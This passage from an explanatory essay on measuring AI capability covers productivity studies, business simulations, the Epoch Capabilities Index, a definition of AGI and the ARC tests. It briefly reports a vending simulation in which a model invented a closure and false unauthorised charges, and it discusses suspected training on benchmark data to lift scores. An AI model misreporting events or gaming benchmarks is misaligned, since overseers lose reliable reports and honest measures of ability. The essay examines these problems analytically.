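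People may also be thinking of the part of the job where AI helps most. Suppose writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI makes it four times as fast. The week's work then takes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of a week, an uplift of only 1.4x. The same reasoning applies to the share of code that AI writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Engineers still have to review and approve that code, so writing only a quarter of the new code themselves doesn't make them four times as fast.

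Software logs don't rely on people's memory. *Vibe Coding* reports data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. In May 2026 the gains to individuals were holding up, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A developer who finishes early but passes more mistakes to a colleague has a high individual uplift, though the team may have none. Logs show what happened on teams that used AI, but without a randomly chosen group that didn't use it, we can only guess what those teams would have done without AI.

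The spread from 1.04x to 4x therefore mostly reflects differences in methods, people and dates. The AI Futures Project's starting value of 2 falls within this range, and these studies don't narrow the estimate much further.

### Leaving AI to run a business

The measures described so far all need a judge, a scorer or a clock. But a business's profit already reflects both its good and bad decisions. Suleyman's test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, relies on this. Evaluators can measure how much money the AI made without judging individual decisions, such as its choice of supplier.

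*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an AI can run a simulated vending machine over a long period by finding products, ordering them by email and keeping the machine stocked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely between runs. In its best run, it ordered stock competently. In its shortest run, it failed to get products into the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced by email that the business was closing. When fees kept leaving the account, it sent an emergency message about unauthorised charges.

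The model was equally capable in both runs, so one profit figure is a poor measure of its ability. Suppose profits vary between runs of the same AI with a standard deviation of $1,000. If testers run two AIs five times each, the difference between their average profits has a standard error of about $630, so a $500 lead would be almost no evidence that one AI is better. Cutting the standard error to $250 would take 32 runs of each. Testers can get by with fewer runs if they give both AIs the same simulated weather and customers, because less of the difference in profit then comes from luck. The average also doesn't show how often an AI's runs collapse, and an owner might prefer a manager who earns less but never tries to close the shop by mistake.

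Profit also depends on market conditions, which need a different correction. If a simulated heatwave triples the sale of cold drinks, even a poor manager makes money. In *AutoVend* (October 2026), an AI agent runs a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. For comparison, the paper includes a conventional program that manages stock by fixed rules. Four of the five AI agents did worse than this program. Their profits alone would not have shown this, because a profit of $9,000 looks excellent unless one knows that a simple rule made $10,000 in the same market. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the AI agents, because designers have refined such rules for this kind of problem, and the rules could not handle a supplier who wanted to renegotiate.

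Real customers also find weaknesses that the programmers of simulated customers did not plan for. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts and partly because the model sold some items for less than they had cost. These were real mistakes, but the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the model, so the shop might have done better with ordinary customers.

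A month in a single real shop can't be rerun under a human manager. A company with 200 similar vending machines could approximate that comparison by assigning 100 at random to the AI and leaving the others to its staff. If monthly profits vary between machines with a standard deviation of $100, the difference between the two groups' average profits would have a standard error of about $14, so an advantage of $50 per machine would be easy to detect. The experiment would measure how well the AI does against the company's current staff in the current market.

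## Putting many test results on one scale

Averaging a win rate against professionals, a time horizon in minutes and a vending machine's profit makes no sense because they have different units. Averaging can mislead even when every score is a percentage, because a strong model that took only hard tests may have a lower average than a weak model that took only easy ones. Forecasters can't rely on a single test for years either, because new models score near 100% on the tests that challenged old models, and old models score near zero on tests hard enough to challenge new ones.

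The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the AI Futures Project used to link revenue to capability, puts many test results on one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of human abilities and adds up how much of each a model has.

### Item response theory

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers. Item response theory, a common statistical solution, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models, using a benchmark's overall score where an exam board would use the answers to single questions. A model's expected score is

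score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. With a slope of 1, the curve passes through these points:

| C − D | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

When the slope is steeper, the same rise in score happens over a smaller range of capability. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%.

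The formula lets us compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an early model took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, and a late model took only a hard one and scored 73%. A middle model took both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Both slopes are 1, and we set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0.

1. The early model scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals the difficulty, 0.
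2. The middle model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so it is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3.
4. The late model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so it is one unit above 3, at 4.

The late model is therefore four units above the early one. The formula also predicts that the late model would have scored 98% on the easy benchmark and the early model 5% on the hard one, had they taken those tests.

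The late model's estimated capability depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the middle model's 27% would put it only half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and the late model's estimate would be 3 instead of 4. The middle model's scores fit either slope, so finding the right one requires another model that took both benchmarks. If that model scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its capability is 3, and it should score 50% on the hard benchmark if the slope there is 1, or 73% if the slope is 2.

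Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because models with scores on many benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks with each other.

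### The zero, the unit and the current score

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the zero or the unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For its published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

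GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale and 19% higher on the published one, so we can't learn anything about the models from either percentage. An index value also means little until we connect it to particular tests. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142 solved 78% of a set of competition maths problems but only 19% of FrontierMath, which is much harder.

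Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page in its catalogue of models, lists 173 as the highest score among the 242 models that Epoch tracks. Epoch had earlier calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The leader at the time of that calculation was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with 162.5. At 14 points a year, the rise to 173 would have taken nine months, but it took less than six.

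Some of that rise may come from re-estimation. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 points in the data behind the 14-point trend and has 152 in the newer catalogue. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. The margins of error are larger than that. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8 and almost completely overlapped the one for GPT-5.5 Pro, so it was hardly possible to tell from the data which model was better.

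### How much one number leaves out

A single number can summarize a model's results reasonably well because models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on average. The remaining differences form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts at fixing real software bugs and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. Another analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number, which its author called "Claudiness", captures much of the variation that the first leaves out.

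The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark at random into two halves and entering each separately would make it count about twice as much, even though the models' answers stayed the same. Developers also choose which results to publish, which can bias the index. Epoch reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but developers can still train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. If they do, the index understates how far those models are behind.

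Ho and colleagues checked their scores against an outside measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used it to predict the horizons of the others. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, so combining the tests seems to add information. The check is only partly independent, because both measures include a lot of programming.

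### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major intelligence tests now follow at least loosely. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. It groups narrow abilities, such as remembering stories, into broad ones, such as long-term memory, and treats the broad ones as parts of general intelligence.

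Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divide them into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. For long-term memory storage, a tester might check whether the model can later recall the gist of a story or keeps following a user's correction without a reminder. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions that no model has seen in training.

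| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

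The zeros for storing memories fit Patel's complaint that models can't learn on the job. The paper scores no model newer than GPT-5, which is now well over a year old, so 57% is a poor guide to current systems. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes a much newer Anthropic model as "almost" AGI, though some of its abilities still fall well behind people's. The model turned a tiny keyboard into a game console with six games after a single request. But this verdict comes from one user's trials and uses a different definition of AGI (as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer), so we can't convert it into a score on the ten abilities.

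#### Adding the abilities up

Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth. This is reasonable, but other reasonable weights produce very different totals. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning each counted for 20% and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5 would score 79%. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would score 44%.

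Whatever the weights, GPT-5's total is at least as high as GPT-4's, because it did at least as well on all ten abilities. A system also has to pass everything to reach the 100% that AGI requires, however the parts are weighted. The weights do affect totals between 0% and 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues present as a measure of the remaining gap to AGI. A total of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work or that the model can do 57% of what a person can.

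Adding the scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which often isn't possible in practice. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, but as an assistant in a biology lab, it would need the same corrections every day. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give this model a total of zero, which is too harsh if it does plenty of useful work without remembering anything. The better rule depends on the job, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation.

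#### A human theory applied to machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ. An examiner can give a person a short test because abilities are correlated in people. Someone who can repeat long lists of digits backwards is likely to reason well, and anyone who passes a written exam can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so these inferences fail for machines. Testers have to check many abilities in a machine that they could take for granted in a person.

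Some abilities also mean something different in a machine. A person's reaction time is a fairly stable trait, but an AI company can make the same model answer faster by running it on more chips, so part of the score for speed depends on the hardware. And a list of human abilities leaves out anything that machines can do and people can't.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask only whether an AI can match an educated adult, and a list of what educated adults can do is a natural way to check. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the AI's abilities are related to one another the way people's are. The objections above would be serious if the score were meant to measure intelligence in general.

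The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, avoids the problem of weights by not combining scores. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI separately on nine scales of five levels each, including language, creativity and the handling of objects. Separate ratings are more useful than a total to a school deciding which skills to teach, but they don't provide a single trend line for forecasters who need one.

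### The missing unit

Epoch describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability, including Epoch's index, has this property. Test scores are only loosely related to the skill behind them, and that skill is only loosely related to what people care about. A loose relation is enough to infer that the higher-scoring of two models is probably better, but comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a much closer one.

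The ECI's equal steps come from assuming that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, each is one unit better than the last, so progress is steady. But if scores rise in a straight line with capability, the gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress has slowed by about a third. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, flat at both ends, which fitted their data as well as the S-shaped curve did.

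Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem because the broad trend looks much the same with either. He worries more about changes in the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that, on their original scale, the best models improved by about 0.35 units per year before April 2024 and 0.69 units per year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and other multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. If designers began to test exactly what the new models were good at, the index would show an acceleration even if general capability had grown steadily.

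The formula should be able to tell steeper benchmarks from faster progress, but only if every benchmark follows the same type of curve. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up and the new benchmarks happened to be steeper. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

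#### A straight line and an exponential

On a chart of the ECI, progress since 2024 looks like a straight line. On a chart of METR's time horizons, it curves upwards ever more steeply. Both charts show much the same progress, because the horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. In round numbers:

| | Start | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 135 | 150 | 165 |
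| 50% time horizon | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 32 hours |

The index rises 15 points in each year, while the horizon grows by three and a half hours in the first year and 28 hours in the second. Someone might expect a gradual change if they see only the index, but a sudden one if they see only the horizon.

The choice of scale greatly affects how large an advance appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, this update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update raised the score by five points, about a fifth of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

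Hardly anyone would accept the first description. Lewis suggests that minutes might exaggerate differences in ability because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might solve in an hour a problem that would take an amateur months of study, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times as good at mathematics. An exponential rise in the time horizon could therefore reflect steady progress through harder and harder tasks. The length of a task would also depend on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired on tasks taken from METR's code.

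In the version of item response theory where every question has the same slope, a unit of ability has a fixed meaning. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, whatever the question. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with games in place of questions. These ratings cover nearly all we want to know about a player's ability, since being good at chess mostly means winning games. But being good at mathematics isn't the same as answering test questions, so a student whose odds of a right answer are twice another's isn't necessarily twice as good a mathematician.

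Lewis concludes that economic figures may be the least bad measure. What customers pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, in a unit everyone understands. Lewis recognises that this measures value rather than capability. These figures also depend on price, brand and everything else that affects demand.

#### A reply from thermometry

A reader of Lewis's post pointed out that temperature had the same problem. Two kinds of thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and early scientists couldn't tell from heat itself which one had equal degrees. The reader wrote that engineers build a model that predicts what they need to know from what they can measure, and keep checking whether it works.

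By that standard the ECI does fairly well. It predicted the time horizons of models that were not used to fit the line. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale increases roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Simple relations like this helped physicists settle on a temperature scale, and a measure that has several such relations to other quantities is more than an arbitrary set of numbers.

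This is a good reason to use the index for prediction. It doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, because a forecaster could make all of these predictions equally well with time horizons, whose steps are completely different. Lewis agrees that thermometry is an encouraging example, but AI researchers have nothing like the freezing point of water to calibrate against. He also grants that some scales are clearly worse than others, and few people would defend one on which Opus 4.6 counts as a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of computing.

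#### Forecasts that need only a ranking

We can still make many useful claims if we know only the order of the models and not the sizes of the steps between them. We can say that a new model is better than an old one, as long as the gap between them is larger than the margin of error. We can also say how many months one developer is behind another. In Epoch's data, Meta's first model to score above GPT-5 was Muse Spark, released eight months after GPT-5, and stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that lag.

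A comparison of two developers' speeds holds on any scale if both cover the same range of capability. If one company takes a year to get from one model's level to another's, and a second company takes six months, the second was twice as fast over that range.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level depend partly on the choice of scale. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, in two years it will have gained 28 points, and time horizons will be about 48 times as long as now. Both figures describe the same models on the same date, so the forecaster can report the result on either scale. But the forecaster has to assume that the index will keep rising in a straight line, because a ranking can't show that it will. Someone who assumes a straight line on a different scale may get a different date.

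Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend on how the scale's points are spaced. METR measured its 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic on the company's own version of the ECI, so the estimate assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point further down. The real acceleration was smaller if points have become easier to gain, and larger if they have become harder to gain. The forecasters who relied on this estimate in November also had evidence that doesn't depend on the index, such as the share of research tasks that AI had automated.

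## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the list of ten human abilities both measure how good a system is at various tasks, regardless of how it became good at them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone shows little about intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or give it almost unlimited practice.

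OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of it being opened to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. In the extreme case, a program could look up every move in a huge stored table, much like Block's conversation machine, and still be useless at anything else.

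A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. Like other inferences from human abilities, this one can fail for machines.

### Skill divided by knowledge and practice

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (V × S × G) / (P + E).

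S is the skill the system reaches on a task, and V is the value we place on that skill. G is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task is from what the system knew and practised. P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and E is its experience, or the relevant new information it receives during practice.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well has 100 lines. If the system's starting state already supplies 10 of them, P is 0.1. If that starting state and the shortest program that plays the practice games perfectly together still leave 50 lines to be written, G is 0.5.

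Suppose three systems learn the card game and each ends up winning 80% of its matches. V is 1, and every practice game contains 1% of the solution for a system that hasn't absorbed it yet.

| System | Practice games | S | G | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 390 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Built-in strategy | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

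The fast learner scores eight times as high as the slow one, although they play equally well. The third system needed the least practice but has the lowest score, because its developers supplied most of the solution.

E counts only information that is new to the system, so the fast learner could play another 1,000 games without lowering its score. P counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task, so the text a language model has read lowers its score only where that text helps with the task.

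The formula can rank a less skilled system above a more skilled one. With the same G, a system that reaches a skill of 0.1 with a P + E of 0.2 would outscore one that reaches 0.9 with a P + E of 2. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach.

Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet thinks the tasks should matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every intelligence on one absolute scale. He points out that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

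Like Legg and Hutter's score, the formula depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly and testers have to approximate it.

### The ARC tests

Chollet published his definition together with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line and make it bounce off any red obstacle it meets.

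The test is designed to keep prior knowledge and experience the same for everyone. All test-takers see the same few examples, and the puzzles require only basic notions that people may be born with, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more steps and rules in each puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

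The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, changed the format for the third version, released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This test consists of 135 small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a better test would measure how much feedback a test-taker needs before it reliably gets the right answer.

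#### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions the AI takes. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as people therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game.

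Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI takes as many actions as people do on the first level, takes twice as many on the second and third, and fails the last two. It scores (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. An AI that took twice as many actions as people but completed every level of every game would score 25%.

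The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, so, like METR's task times, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed.

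#### What the tests leave unmeasured

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on an earlier competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game.

| Term in the formula | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Share of puzzles with exactly the right answer | Levels completed |
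| Generalisation difficulty | New puzzles, but no measurement | New games, but no measurement |
| Prior knowledge | Puzzles that need little, but no check on what the AI brings | The same |
| Experience | The same few examples for everyone | Number of actions compared with people |

ARC-AGI-3 used a practical check that its games were different enough from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This check resembles Chollet's G, but it compares the games with each other rather than with a model's training data.

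Reasoning between actions doesn't count toward the score either, so a model can evaluate hundreds of possible moves and be scored only on the one it makes. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports the cost of each test, which reflects much of this reasoning, but a cheap test can still depend on extensive earlier training.

### What the rising scores show

If the ARC tests measured learning efficiency well, developers couldn't raise scores just by giving their models more practice. ARC-AGI-1 resisted such gains for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved around 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-coded operations, and scores stayed near that level until 2024.

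ARC-AGI-2 didn't stay difficult for as long. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how practice could have contributed to this. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles are really new to it.

The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with both early tests. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are ARC's codes for the colours, but the instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much its score depended on that data.

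A score alone doesn't measure how efficiently a system learns. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their program solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. It has hardly any training and no neural network, and it looks for short programs that reproduce the examples. Its score is far below 92.5%, but it may make better use of what it starts with. Testing this would require measuring the knowledge its creators built in and the knowledge the leading models gained in training, and nobody has measured either.

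#### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the best models scored below 1% in spring 2026, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The table gives results under the foundation's standard conditions on the semi-private games, which it uses for official scores.

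| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

After GPT-5.6 Sol's result, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would put scores near the test's maximum by the end of the year. That extrapolation seemed bold, since the model still failed at most of the games.

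ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may also have helped, because Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private test with similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

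The result would still have some value even if the models had practised on similar games, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. The foundation also designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so models can't have succeeded by memorising public solutions. But nobody knows how much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% came from faster learning and how much from a better starting point.

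The foundation had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one set-up Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once leading models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. For these models, counting actions adds less information beyond the number of levels completed than the designers had expected.

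Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the games, but it cost about 27 times as much per game. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, before small bonuses. Chollet's formula covers only the information a learner needs, though he notes that computing, time or energy could matter more for some purposes.

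### Is the harness part of the system?

Astra's 62.7% score and its record of using fewer actions than people come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own tools to keep the model's private reasoning between actions and to summarise long histories.

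| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also corrects the site's own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra still leads by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

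OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. After every action, the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model could see its earlier moves but not why it had made them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

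Researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few of the public games. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this gap as a sign that such a harness mostly adds its designers' own strategies. In Chollet's formula, the part of the harness that helps only with ARC games would count as prior knowledge.

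Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems right, because the people who took the test remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, and a fair comparison should let the AI do the same.

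The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. But it doesn't show what a model can do "by itself", since some software always has to pass the game to the model and return its moves. A model trained with a better memory may also lose more from this interface than other models.

Software that the model writes during the test is harder to judge. In a third set-up, where it could run code, Astra wrote its own tools, including a program for finding its way through a maze and another for predicting where guards would move. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no tools. In Chollet's terms, though, a program that a system writes to handle a new task is the skill it has acquired, so the ability to write it should count as intelligence, although access to a computer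 makes the comparison with people unequal.

Researchers can measure how much a harness contributes by changing it while keeping the model the same. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses this design on the public games, with four versions of an agent and two OpenAI models. Without such a comparison, claims like the one in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 inside the company's own harness, are hard to interpret.

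Astra's results appear to be the most recent top scores, and EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two figures on 28 October. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation for the next version of the benchmark.

### When it matters how a system learned

Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiency accounts for everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Whether to use Chollet's definition or one based on success at goals depends largely on what someone wants to predict.

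A customer who needs a contract translated doesn't care whether the AI learned the language from a thousand pages or a trillion. Someone forecasting AI's effect on translators' jobs can mostly ignore the difference too. Developers can also copy a skill once a system has it. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice, spread over a million copies, would come to about 16 days each, which is less than most people need to become good at a difficult game.

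How a system acquired its skills matters more when the work keeps changing. Suppose AI A succeeds at 95% of familiar tasks and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while AI B succeeds at 85% and 75%. If a tenth of a firm's tasks are unfamiliar, A succeeds at 88.5% of all tasks and B at 84%. If half are unfamiliar, A succeeds at 62.5% and B at 80%. B is the better choice once more than about 18% of the tasks are unfamiliar, but A would always score higher on a test made up only of familiar tasks.

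Developers can often make unfamiliar tasks familiar to a system by training it more. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can check their answers exactly. It predicts that companies will pay for that training where the returns are good, so a system that learns inefficiently could still have a large economic effect. But extra training works less well for small tasks specific to one workplace, which is why Patel considers learning on the job so important.

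Researchers have not shown that ARC scores correlate with performance on unfamiliar work, which makes the scores less useful for predicting it. Chollet acknowledged this gap in 2019. He expected an AI with human-level scores to be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but called the idea highly speculative. Opus 5 now scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so researchers could test the prediction. They could give several models a series of new tasks from real workplaces, count the corrections each model needs before it works reliably, and check whether models with higher ARC scores need fewer.
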